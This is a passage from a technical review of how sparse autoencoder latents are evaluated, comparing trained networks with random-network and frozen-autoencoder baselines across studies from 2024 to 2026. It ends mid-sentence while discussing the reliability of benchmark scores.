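Two studies in 2024 compared latents with known facts instead of using descriptions. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used transformers trained on chess and Othello games recorded as lists of moves. The records never show the board, so a network has to infer where the pieces are. For chess, the group checked 768 facts of the form "there is a white knight on f3", one for each of the twelve kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares.

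The group treated each latent as a detector that is on when its activation exceeds some fraction t of its maximum. A detector's precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and its recall is the share of true cases it catches. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Coverage takes the best F1 score that any latent achieves for each fact and averages these scores over all the facts. The second measure, board reconstruction, uses only latents with a precision of at least 0.95, predicts the whole board from them, and scores the prediction by F1. The best results were these:

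| Game and measure | SAE on random network | SAE on trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The gap in reconstruction is very large. Chance alone can produce coverage above zero, so the random network's coverage of 0.27 in Othello is less damaging to the method than it looks. If a fact is true a quarter of the time, a latent that is on at random half the time has a precision of 0.25, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 score of 0.33. Much of the difference between the games probably arises because an Othello square holds a disc of a given color far more often than a chess square holds a particular piece.

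Karvonen and colleagues also found that doubling the dictionary from 4,096 to 8,192 latents improved scores on their new measures but did not change the loss recovered at a given sparsity. The older measure therefore missed a difference in quality even between autoencoders for the same trained network.

In the second study, *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained autoencoders on ESM-2, a language model that processes proteins as sequences of amino acids. The version they used has six layers with 320 neurons each, and each autoencoder had 10,240 latents. They compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which biologists have marked binding sites, structural regions and other parts of proteins. A latent matched a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins.

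Simon and Zou changed the definition of recall because latents often mark only part of a region that the database labels. One latent marked two positions in every tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long, and none outside these domains. It covered only 1.1 percent of the labeled positions, so its ordinary F1 score was about 0.02. Under the new definition, a domain counted as found if the latent marked any part of it, which raised both recall and F1 to 1.

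Up to 2,548 latents per layer matched a Swiss-Prot concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices and biases and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled network. None of the new latents matched a concept, although hundreds responded to individual amino acids. These are the protein equivalent of the single-token latents that Bricken's group had found. The comparison was slightly unequal because they tried 20 training settings per layer for the real network and 6 for the shuffled one, but that can hardly explain a difference between thousands and none.

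### The state of the evidence at the end of 2024

By the end of 2024 it was reasonable to believe that sparse autoencoders could find things a network had learned. In three settings, latents from trained networks did much better than latents from random networks on tests that could not be passed using word identity alone. The results for chess and proteins were especially convincing because the standard was independent of the method.

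A high average auto-interpretability score was not good evidence of the same thing. Only one of these three studies compared such scores on ordinary text, and in 2023 it found a higher median for the random network than for the trained one. Researchers could have responded by reporting single-token latents separately, or by always giving a random network's score next to the trained network's.

The controls had also covered only small networks. Bricken's transformer had one layer, which made a latent's effect on the output easy to calculate, and the game and protein models were tiny by the standards of 2024. Results from board games also don't necessarily carry over to language. Heap and colleagues point out that a rare word often corresponds to a distinct concept, so text already has the kind of sparse structure that an autoencoder is designed to find, whereas a useful concept in chess need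 not be rare. Their 2025 comparison found similar auto-interpretability scores for trained and random versions of larger language models in many settings.

All three studies randomized the network and trained the autoencoder as usual. Probe researchers had learned to also check how much of a result came from training the probe itself. An autoencoder has far more trainable parameters than a linear probe, but none of the three studies tested how well it would score if part of it stayed random. Other researchers introduced that control in 2026.

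## Interpretable sparse features in random transformers, 2025

In January 2025, Heap and colleagues at the University of Bristol published *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. Adebayo's group had made a similar comparison for saliency maps in 2018. In the largest model, latents from the random copies got about the same auto-interpretability scores as latents from the trained model. But most of the random copies' latents were active on a single word or word fragment, and counting the tokens that activate each latent distinguished the random networks from the trained ones.

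### Five versions of each model

The group used Pythia, a family of language models built for research, in sizes of 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. A Pythia model first looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, which gives it a list of numbers called the token's embedding. Each layer then adds its own output to that list. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and the group trained its autoencoders on it, using five versions of each model:

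| Version | Embeddings | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Learned | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Fully re-randomized | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise input | A new random vector at every position | Learned |

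The three random versions differ in how much they keep from training. The version that keeps the trained embeddings is only partly untrained, because the embeddings still encode which tokens resemble each other. The fully re-randomized version keeps only the typical size of the numbers in each weight matrix, which can still matter because it controls how fast the residual stream grows from layer to layer. The step 0 version doesn't have even this information from training. In the larger models, the total activation of the latents differed more from the trained model's at step 0 than in the re-randomized versions, and the group suspected that weight size was the reason.

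The noise-input version tests the scoring procedure. It keeps the trained weights but gives the word "small" a new random vector each time it occurs, so no latent can learn to follow the word. If latents from this version also scored well, the procedure would be giving high scores to any latent.

The main autoencoders were all TopK autoencoders, with 32 active latents per token and a dictionary 64 times the width of the residual stream, or 32,768 latents for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. The group trained each autoencoder on 100 million tokens from RedPajama, a public collection of text. They covered every layer of the smaller models, every second layer of the 1-billion model and every fourth layer of the largest. They drew 100 latents at random from each autoencoder. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 wrote a description of each latent and then took the fuzzing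 test on marked passages.

The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the probability that Llama rates a randomly chosen passage with correct marks above one with wrong marks. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

### Scores by model size and layer

On the 6.9-billion model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlap across the layers, while the noise-input version stays near 0.5. The appendix includes individual scores for 16 latents from each version of this model, two from each of eight layers. Their averages are:

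| Version | Layers 0 to 12 | Layers 16 to 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Fully re-randomized | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Noise input | 0.51 | 0.47 |

Each average covers only eight latents and has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so the smaller differences mean little. Over all 16 latents, the trained model averages 0.85 and the three random versions average 0.87, 0.87 and 0.84. In this sample, the trained model falls behind in the upper layers, which should contain its most abstract features.

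Chance in the choice of latents cannot explain why the scores of trained and random networks overlap in the main experiment. Scores have a standard deviation of about 0.1 across latents, so an average over 100 latents has a standard error of about 0.01. A real gap of 0.05 between a trained and a random network would be visible.

Heap and colleagues describe the random versions' scores as relatively low for Pythia-70M, with a gap that narrows as the models grow, although in their caption for the 70M curves they emphasize how similar the versions are. They write that by 410 million parameters, the scores do not distinguish trained models from random ones. Scores also declined toward the upper layers in the three smaller models, but not in the 1-billion-parameter model.

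The narrowing gap may come partly from the dictionaries, which grow with the models. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The largest model's dictionary has enough latents for five per token, while the smallest model's has fewer latents than there are tokens. Scores rose with model size in every version except the noise-input one, and the group offered a related explanation for this, that latents in a larger dictionary can be more specific. But one of their experiments counts against both explanations. On Pythia-160M, the results hardly changed when they varied the dictionary size from 16 to 128 times the width of the residual stream.

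The other common measures did not separate trained from random networks much better. Explained variance for the random versions was closer to the trained model's than to the noise-input version's, which was often far lower. The noise-input version's reconstruction error also tended to rise from layer to layer while the others' fell. The normal distribution has the most randomness of any distribution with a given mean and variance, so it has little structure for an autoencoder to learn.

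The pattern held when the group repeated parts of the study with a billion training tokens, with 16 active latents instead of 32, and with five random seeds on the smallest model. They also trained deliberately poor autoencoders on Pythia-1B, with a dictionary only twice the width of the stream and four active latents per token. These did clearly worse on explained variance and the loss-based measure, but their auto-interpretability scores stayed close to those of the normal autoencoders. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder captures most of what is in the activations, even for a trained network. The score does reflect some defects, since it fell sharply toward the upper layers when the group trained autoencoders for the same model on a million tokens instead of a billion.

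### What the latents respond to

The latents printed in the appendix give a better idea of the difference than the averages do. These seven come from the 6.9-billion model:

| Version and layer | Found in the printed passages | Llama's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, 4 | "Black" in many contexts | The color black | 0.993 |
| Trained, 20 | Dunham, Jolie, Colman | Parts of surnames | 0.900 |
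| Trained, 28 | Procter & Gamble | Short fragments of words | 0.713 |
| Step 0, 8 | "$" | The dollar sign | 0.937 |
| Fully re-randomized, 24 | "vegetables" | The word "vegetables" | 0.960 |
| Fully re-randomized, 16 | "cou" in "couple" and "Découvrir" | Polite expressions of gratitude | 0.946 |
| Fully re-randomized, 28 | "thel" in "Ethel" | Places where people gather | 0.937 |

The latents for "vegetables" and the dollar sign are single-token latents like those Bricken and colleagues found in their shuffled transformer. The first replies to the study focused on such latents. Some researchers, including Sam Marks and Adam Karvonen, who had led the 2024 work on board games, accepted the results but thought the scoring pipeline explained part of them. Single-token latents are easy to predict, so they raise a random network's average score.

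The last two rows of the table suggest another fault in the pipeline. "Polite expressions of gratitude" has nothing to do with the letters "cou", yet the score is 0.946. The trained model's latent for Procter & Gamble received a description that was only vague, and its score is 0.713. The latents with bad descriptions may have other triggers that the five printed passages do not include, or Llama may be able to pass the test without the description. When a latent is tied to one token, the correct marks fall on that token in passage after passage, while wrongly placed marks fall on assorted words. If Llama gets several passages together, it can identify the correct marks from the repetition.

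Scoring each latent with another latent's description would show how much of the score comes from the description. If the "cou" latent still scored 0.9 with the description for "vegetables", the test would be measuring repetition. Hewitt and Liang's control task for probes uses the same idea. The noise-input version cannot reveal this problem because its latents do not repeat a token.

### Token entropy

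To measure how closely a latent is tied to particular tokens, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activate it most and added up its activation on each distinct token. Write $p_t$ for the share of the total that falls on token t. The entropy of the latent is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

A latent that is active on one token has an entropy of 0 bits. If 90 percent of its activation falls on one token and 10 percent on another, the entropy is

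$$0.9\cdot\log_2\frac{1}{0.9}+0.1\cdot\log_2\frac{1}{0.1}=0.14+0.33=0.47\text{ bits}$$

An even spread over eight tokens gives 3 bits, because each term is $\tfrac18\cdot 3$ and there are eight of them.

This measure did separate the trained networks from the random ones. In the trained models, entropy rose from the lower layers to the upper ones, as expected if later layers represent things that many different words can express. In the random versions, it tended to be lower and did not rise this way. The 16 latents printed for each version follow the same pattern. Their entropies seem to be rescaled rather than in bits, so only comparisons between them are useful. The trained model's average rises from 0.14 in layers 0 to 12 to 0.52 in layers 16 to 28, while the averages of the three random versions stay between 0.07 and 0.16 in both groups of layers.

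High entropy alone is not a sign of quality. The noise-input latents average 0.56 and 0.52, about the same as the trained model's upper layers, although they respond to nothing in particular. The highest entropy of all 80 latents, 0.738, belongs to one in layer 24 of the trained model. Llama's explanation was only that it concerned parts of words, and the score was 0.698. So some of the trained model's rise in entropy comes from latents that nobody has managed to describe.

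Score and entropy are much more informative together. When the group plotted them against each other for individual latents, the noise-input latents combined high entropy with low scores. The two measures were negatively correlated in the random networks, so descriptions tended to work worse for latents that responded to more tokens. Only the trained networks had latents with both high entropy and high scores. Among the printed examples, three of the trained model's 16 latents have an entropy above 0.4 and a score above 0.85. They respond to numbers in addresses, to surnames, and to words about funerals and memorials. None of the 48 latents from random networks reaches an entropy of 0.4. These cutoffs were chosen after looking at the data, so the counts illustrate the pattern but don't test it.

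Token entropy is also only a rough proxy for abstractness, as the group acknowledged. A latent that is equally active on "make", "makes" and "making" has an entropy of 1.58 bits, but it represents little more than a single word. A latent that is active on "bank" only in text about finance has an entropy of zero, even though it depends on context. A random network with learned embeddings could produce the first, while the second would be good evidence of learning. Distinguishing them would require comparing passages where a latent is active on a token with passages where it is inactive on the same token.

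Trained networks have many token-bound latents as well. Dooms and Wilhelm (2024), in *Tokenized SAEs*, had found that many latents in RES-JB, a public set of autoencoders for the language model GPT-2 Small, mostly follow simple statistics of the input. They suspected that frequent, simple patterns dominate an autoencoder's training. Their remedy was to give the decoder a learned vector for each token, which it adds to the reconstruction automatically:

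$$\hat{x}=W_df+b_d+v_{\text{token}}$$

With this change, the latents only need to explain what the token's identity leaves out, and the researchers reported significantly more interesting latents. It would also make a random network a fairer control, since the autoencoder could no longer score highly merely by learning to identify individual tokens.

### Why a random network yields sparse latents

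Heap and colleagues considered two explanations for finding interpretable sparse features in random transformers. Text may already consist of sparse features in superposition, which random layers preserve, or random layers may make any input look sparse.

The first explanation follows from a line of algebra if a layer is linear. Suppose the input x is a combination of directions, the columns of a matrix D, with a list of strengths s that are mostly zero. A random weight matrix W then gives

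$$x=Ds\quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx=(WD)s$$

The output has new directions, the columns of WD, but the same strengths s. If three features out of thousands were present before the layer, the same three are present after it. An autoencoder trained on the output can learn the new directions and recover the old features, even though W is untrained.

Recovery also requires the new directions to stay far enough apart. Large random matrices roughly preserve angles. If two directions are perpendicular, the cosine of the angle between their images typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, where m is the number of outputs. That is 0.044 for the 512 numbers in the residual stream of Pythia-70M and 0.016 for the 4,096 numbers in the largest model. Wider random networks should therefore keep features apart better, which may be another reason their latents scored better.

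With a ReLU, the argument holds only in part. Take a random layer with two inputs, two outputs and no biases:

$$g(x_1,x_2)=\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+2x_2),\;\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1+x_2)\big)$$

The first feature, x = (1, 0), gives the output (1, 0), and doubling the feature doubles the output to (2, 0). A feature that occurs alone thus keeps the same direction at every strength. The second feature, (0, 1), gives (2, 1). Both together give (3, 0), not the sum (3, 1), because the first feature switches off a unit that the second one needs. Random layers preserve sparse structure best when few features occur at a time. In a transformer, the residual stream also helps because each layer adds to the embedding instead of replacing it, so the token's identity remains in the total even if everything the layers add is arbitrary.

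The group examined both explanations with artificial data, following a recipe from Sharkey and colleagues. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and made each data point from about five of them. At the right strength of the sparsity penalty, an autoencoder recovered the directions nearly perfectly, so the method works when the features are known to exist. The group then sent the data through a small random network with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU units. For comparison, they did the same with normally distributed data of equal mean and variance, which has no sparse features.

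The true features of the random network's output are unknown, so the group measured the effective number of active latents the autoencoder needed to explain a given share of the variance. Before passing through the random network, the data with sparse features needed far fewer active latents than the normally distributed data. Afterward, the difference was much smaller. The random network made even structureless input look fairly sparse, which favors the second explanation.

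Real word vectors gave a similar result. GloVe, a set of 400,000 word vectors based on which words occur together, was sparser than normally distributed vectors, but by a smaller margin than the artificial data. Both became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through the random network. However, data may also be easy for an autoencoder to reconstruct without containing sparse features. If a random network stretches some directions and shrinks others, most of the variance lies in a few directions, and a handful of latents can cover them.

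The noise-input version tests the second explanation better than these experiments do, at least for the auto-interpretability scores. Its latents scored at chance, whereas some should have been describable if layers created describable latents on their own. Structure that a layer creates from noise has no connection to the words in the passage, so no description of the words can predict it. The high scores must therefore depend on consistent information about tokens in the input, which the random layers pass along. It is less clear whether the layers also sharpen that information. The comparison is incomplete, because the noise-input version has trained weights and nobody in the study fed noise to a random transformer. The group left the question of mechanism to later work.

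### Features of the text or of the network

A random network that passes on its input is performing a simple computation, and an autoencoder that detects this is correct. The fully re-randomized model's activations differ when the token is "vegetables", and the latent correctly detects that difference. Heap and colleagues acknowledge in the final version of their paper that autoencoders might faithfully interpret such simple computation.

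Whether the random network is a proper control therefore depends on the claim. Descriptions can predict the activity of latents in a random network too, so a high score there is no objection to the claim that a latent's description predicts its activity. But a random network has learned nothing, which makes it a proper control for the claim that a latent corresponds to something the model learned. Researchers usually want to make this second claim, and a safety reviewer needs it. Suppose a reviewer finds a latent described as "deception" with a score of 0.95. If the latent is active only on the word "deceive", a random network with the same vocabulary could have produced it, and it is not evidence of whether the model deceives.

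Critics of sparse autoencoders regard single-token latents as one case of a wider problem. An autoencoder learns to represent a layer's activations on a body of text as sparsely as possible. It receives no information about how later layers use those activations, so it may find patterns from the text that are present in the activations but that the network doesn't use in its computation.

For example, a network that recommends wine might store 20 measurements of each dish in its early layers, such as sweetness, fat and chili heat, and use only those measurements in its later layers. If a dish's measurements all have size 1, representing them with 20 separate latents adds 20 to the autoencoder's penalty on total activation, while a single latent pointing in the direction of the dish adds only $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. An autoencoder with enough latents will therefore learn one for goulash,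 one for pad thai and so on. Each would get an excellent score, although no later layer uses the identity of the dish. The network could still recommend a wine for a dish with a new combination of measurements, but the list of latents would not show how.

This network is trained, so a comparison with random weights cannot fully detect the problem. But the problem may be less severe in language models than this example suggests. The wine network always does the same task, whereas a language model handles tax law in one passage and Latin grammar in the next, so most of what it can represent is irrelevant at any given moment. The variables it computes with may therefore be sparse, at least between subjects, and an autoencoder with a limited dictionary has too few latents to give each combination within each subject its own. It may also be useful for a reviewer to know that a model represents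 certain information, such as its user's identity, even if the model uses that information in another form.

Evidence about how a particular latent affects later computation can settle the question for that latent. One way to get this evidence is to test the latent's effect on the next token, as Bricken and colleagues had done. Heap's group did not run this test. A trained model's latents can fail it, and such a failure can be informative.

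### From a claim about autoencoders to a claim about metrics

The study's claim became narrower between its first version and its last. The January 2025 title said that autoencoders can interpret random transformers, and the conclusion described the latents of random and trained models as "approximately equally interpretable", measured by auto-interpretability. Readers could take this as praise for a method that works on any network or as proof that its findings are meaningless. Some took it as proof that the findings are meaningless and compared the result to a well-known demonstration in which a brain-scanning analysis found apparent activity in a dead salmon.

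For ICLR 2026, Heap and colleagues changed the title to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The abstract now limits the similarity to "many settings", calls the common measures useful but insufficient, and recommends routine random baselines and measures aimed at abstractness. This version fits the evidence better, because the experiments compared scores, and the entropy results show that similar scores came from different kinds of latents. Even the new title is somewhat too broad, since token entropy is also an automated measure and did distinguish the networks. Other measures have since been questioned for different reasons. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin found two measures in the standard benchmark SAEBench too unreliable to use.

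The study therefore gives no reason to discard the autoencoders. Individual latents can still reflect what a model learned, as the ones for surnames and funerals suggest, but showing this for any latent requires evidence that a random network could not have produced.

Most research groups have enough compute to run the recommended baseline. Training and scoring the autoencoders on a single A100 graphics processor took about 70 hours for one version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model and about one hour for the 70-million-parameter model. Adding one random version to an analysis of the trained model roughly doubles the compute. Measuring entropy adds almost none, since it uses the same passages from which Llama writes its descriptions.

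## Sparse autoencoders compared with partly random versions of themselves, 2026

Heap and colleagues had trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on random language models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead used a trained language model and gave the autoencoder random parts that training could not change, or could change only within limits. If such an autoencoder scores as well as a fully trained one, the score is not evidence that training found the right latents. The researchers report in their abstract that the partly random versions match the trained ones. The detailed results are more mixed, and the version that came closest could still learn a great deal.

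### Freezing part of an autoencoder

Each latent has two directions. Its encoder direction determines which activations switch the latent on, and its decoder direction is what the latent adds to the reconstruction. Training normally adjusts both. Korznikov's group compared the usual autoencoder with three restricted versions:

| Version | Encoder directions | Decoder directions |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Learned | Learned |
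| Frozen Decoder | Learned | Random and fixed |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | Learned | Random at first, then free to turn as long as the cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more |
| Frozen Encoder | Random and fixed, with learned thresholds | Learned |

The right control depends on the score. Auto-interpretability scores depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The Frozen Encoder is the stricter control for these scores because the Frozen Decoder control still trains the encoder, which has about 170 million weights for the smaller language model in the study. Reconstruction and editing use both the encoder and the decoder.

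A frozen autoencoder can also reflect what the language model learned in its own training. One Frozen Encoder latent responded to names of sports teams. A random direction can do this if the model gives similar activations to texts about sport. When one of these activations happens to lie far along the random direction, similar ones tend to as well, and the learned threshold switches the latent off for most other texts. Such a latent is evidence that the language model groups sports teams together, but training the autoencoder did not find the direction.

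### Known features in artificial data

The group first tested fully trained autoencoders on artificial data, where the right answer is known. They drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in 100 dimensions and built each data point as a sum of a few of them:

$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{3200}b_i\,c_i\,f_i$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. About 20 features were present at a time. In the simpler setting, all features were equally common. In the more realistic one, the rarest feature appeared in about three of every million data points and the most common in about six of every hundred. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active at a time. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with at least one decoder direction was above 0.8.

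The group tried four designs. BatchTopK is a form of TopK that fixes the number of active latents for a whole batch, so some inputs get more than others. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero when it falls below a learned threshold. Matryoshka autoencoders must also reconstruct the input from smaller parts of the dictionary. The table shows the share of features each design recovered.

| Design | Equal frequencies | Varied frequencies |
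|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained 67 percent of the variance when features were equally frequent and 71 percent when their frequencies varied, so they could reconstruct most of the data without finding the directions that had produced it. With varied frequencies, almost all the features they did find were among the most common.

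In the abstract of the February 2026 preprint, the group gave only the 9 percent figure and wrote that autoencoders fail at their core task. The TopK results were in an appendix. In the abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for the ICML 2026 conference, the group instead attributed the 7 to 9 percent to three of the four designs. It also narrowed its conclusion, from the claim that current autoencoders do not reliably decompose a model's mechanisms to the claim that current metrics cannot certify that autoencoders have learned meaningful features.

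The group suspected the training objective because they thought minimizing reconstruction error rewards any sparse representation of the input, whether or not it matches the true features. But TopK also minimizes reconstruction error, and it found nearly every feature in the simpler setting, so the objective cannot be the whole explanation. How an autoencoder selects its active latents must also matter. The group regarded TopK's success as an artifact of simple data, since a trained TopK autoencoder did not clearly beat its frozen versions on a real language model.

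It is reasonable to give more weight to failing an easy test than to passing one, but this test is not easy in every respect. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how crowded the artificial data are. Suppose all strengths are 1 and the encoder already uses the true directions. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in size, so the 19 other features present add noise of about

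$$0.1\cdot\sqrt{19}\approx0.44$$

to each latent's reading. An absent feature then reads 1 or more about 1 percent of the time. That makes about 35 false readings, compared with 20 features that are really present. With 2,304 dimensions and 160 of 73,728 features present, the sizes in the group's main experiment on a language model, the same calculation gives only about 5 false readings. Nobody knows how many features a real language model has, but the artificial data may well be harder to decompose.

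In a later version of the paper, Korznikov and colleagues added results on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with 16,384 features, many of which occur only together with others. They measured recovery by the average cosine between each true feature and the closest latent. TopK with 100 active latents had an explained variance of 0.947 and a recovery of 0.825, while Matryoshka with 20 active latents had 0.773 and 0.309. An explained variance of about 0.8 therefore does not prove that an autoencoder has found the features. However, the eight autoencoders rank in the same order by explained variance as by recovery, except that two with nearly equal values trade places.

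### Frozen autoencoders on Gemma and Llama

For the main comparison, the group used activations from two language models, Google's small Gemma-2-2B and Meta's larger Llama-3-8B. They trained each autoencoder on 500 million tokens, with 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. They measured explained variance, auto-interpretability and two scores from the benchmark SAEBench.

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents can identify a labeled concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. It picks the latents whose activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a linear probe on them. A probe that guessed at random would score 0.5.

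The editing score comes from RAVEL, a test of whether a change to a few latents can change one fact and leave others alone. For example, it takes the latents for "Paris" and replaces some of them with their values for "Tokyo". After a successful edit, the language model places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. To decide which latents to replace, the test trains a mask on examples. The score is the average of two rates:

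$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{cause}+\text{isolation}}{2}$$

Cause is how often the intended fact changes, and isolation is how often the other facts stay the same. These are the results for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 latents active per token on average:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
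| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The Soft-Frozen Decoder nearly matches the fully trained autoencoder on explained variance and equals it on editing. The Frozen Decoder and Frozen Encoder lose about a third or more of the explained variance. Results with JumpReLU were similar, with explained variance of 0.85 for the fully trained autoencoder, 0.79 for the Soft-Frozen Decoder, 0.58 for the Frozen Decoder and 0.60 for the Frozen Encoder. On editing with BatchTopK, the group reports 0.57 to 0.62 for the Frozen Decoder at 160 or more active latents, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the fully trained version. The table's value of 0.554 is slightly below the range reported for the Frozen Decoder.

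The group measured auto-interpretability with the detection test, using GPT-4o-mini as the language model, 200 latents per autoencoder and 100 passages per latent. Fully trained BatchTopK latents averaged 0.90 and Soft-Frozen ones 0.88, where guessing gives 0.5. Only about 30 percent of the Frozen Encoder's latents scored above 0.7. The average score therefore distinguishes a trained encoder from a random one, but a good score for a single latent is weak evidence, because thousands of random directions in the same dictionary would also pass.

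The abstract compares the baselines with the trained autoencoder on three measures: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The baseline figures for interpretability and editing fit the Soft-Frozen Decoder, but the figure for probing fits the Frozen Decoder. No single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on all three measures. The Soft-Frozen Decoder scores only 0.66 on probing, and the Frozen Decoder scores only 0.55 on editing.

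The group drew the Frozen Decoder's directions from a distribution with the same covariance as Gemma's activations, so the directions were already weighted toward the dimensions in which the activations vary most. Explained variance was 0.57, compared with 0.43 when the directions were spread evenly over all dimensions.

Autoencoders with a fixed random decoder came closest to fully trained ones in probing with one latent, where a JumpReLU autoencoder scored 0.704 when fully trained and 0.702 with an evenly spread Frozen Decoder. With five latents the fully trained version led by 0.843 to 0.771, and on layer 19 it led even with one latent, by 0.813 to 0.727. The group suspected that frozen versions probe well because, among tens of thousands of latents, some correlate with almost any concept by chance. That is plausible for the Frozen Encoder, but the Frozen Decoder's encoder is trained and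 could have learned the concepts.

### How much a Soft-Frozen Decoder can learn

The claim that random baselines match trained autoencoders rests mostly on the Soft-Frozen Decoder, so it matters how random that version is. A decoder direction d that has turned as far as the limit allows is

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u$$

Here r is the random start and u is a direction perpendicular to it that training can choose freely. Both have length 1, and the factor is 0.6 because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In two dimensions, a latent that starts at (1, 0) can turn to (0.8, 0.6), which raises its cosine with the target (0, 1) from 0 to 0.6.

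The following comparison with pure chance is not in the paper. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a given target varies around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304}=1/48$, or about 0.02. The best of 73,728 random directions lies about 4.3 standard deviations above zero:

$$\frac{4.3}{48}\approx0.09$$

With a fixed random decoder, the closest latent to a given feature therefore has a cosine of only about 0.09 with it. Under the Soft-Frozen rule, any latent can reach about 0.6, and the one with the best start can reach

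$$0.8\cdot0.09+0.6\cdot\sqrt{1-0.09^2}\approx0.67$$

The squared cosine is the share of a feature's variance that a single latent can reproduce. That share is less than 1 percent for the best fixed direction and up to 45 percent for the best Soft-Frozen one. Even if each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, training could still give it a perpendicular component of up to 0.31, more than three times the alignment available by chance.

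Starting from the same evenly spread directions, BatchTopK explained 43 percent of the variance with a fixed decoder and 78.5 percent with a Soft-Frozen one. The fully trained version explained 85.2 percent, so letting the directions turn by up to 37 degrees closed more than four fifths of the gap. On editing, it closed the whole gap, raising the score from 0.562 to 0.728. The Soft-Frozen Decoder's success on these two tests therefore comes largely from what its decoder learned.

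Korznikov and colleagues interpret the same success as evidence of lazy training, in which a network reduces its error through small changes to its weights without changing what its units represent. They had noticed that a normally trained JumpReLU autoencoder reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5 percent of its training, while most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starts. After 10 percent, explained variance was 0.82 and the cosines between the directions and their starts clustered around 0.8. Explained variance was 0.86 at the end of training. They called the adjustments vanishingly small and chose the limit of 0.8 to test whether such adjustments are enough.

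They also calculated the chance that at least one Soft-Frozen latent could turn far enough to point exactly at a given feature. For Gemma the chance is below $10^{-315}$. The calculation is correct, and the limit on turning also rules out recovery by the looser standard of the artificial test. To end up with a cosine of 0.8 with a feature, a latent would have to start with a cosine of at least 0.28, more than 13 standard deviations above average. The Soft-Frozen Decoder shows that an autoencoder can score well on several tests without containing the exact direction of any feature chosen in advance. But a latent with a cosine of 0.6 with a feature can still respond to it and help reconstruct it, so these results do not show that the autoencoder learned nothing.

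The group wrote that they hoped to improve evaluation and were "not [giving] a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm", much as Adebayo's group had said of saliency methods in 2018. The later version of the paper includes a short protocol for new designs, in which researchers train all three frozen versions on the same data as the new autoencoder, score them on the same tests, use several random seeds where possible, and interpret the gap on each test separately instead of declaring an overall pass or failure. Interpreted this way, the group's own results support different conclusions for reconstruction, probing and editing.

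### What the benchmark scores can distinguish

Two autoencoders may also get similar scores because the test is insensitive. An edit that changes nothing has a cause rate of 0 and an isolation rate of nearly 1, so its RAVEL score is close to 0.5. For example, one of the frozen autoencoders for Llama explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing, but it scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained ones scored only 0.527 and 0.533.

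On layer 19 of Gemma, too, all versions scored between 0.49 and 0.52. The frozen versions match the trained ones there mainly because none of them edits facts effectively. The test is informative on layer 12, where the fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.72, the Frozen Encoder 0.64 and the Frozen Decoder 0.55. Measured from 0.5, those are gains of 0.22, 0.14 and 0.05, so using a fixed random decoder removes about three quarters of the gain.

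Chanin examined the benchmark itself. For one part of the audit, Chanin ran each SAEBench test five times on the same published autoencoder for Gemma, changing only the test's random seed. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two single runs differ reliably only if the gap exceeds

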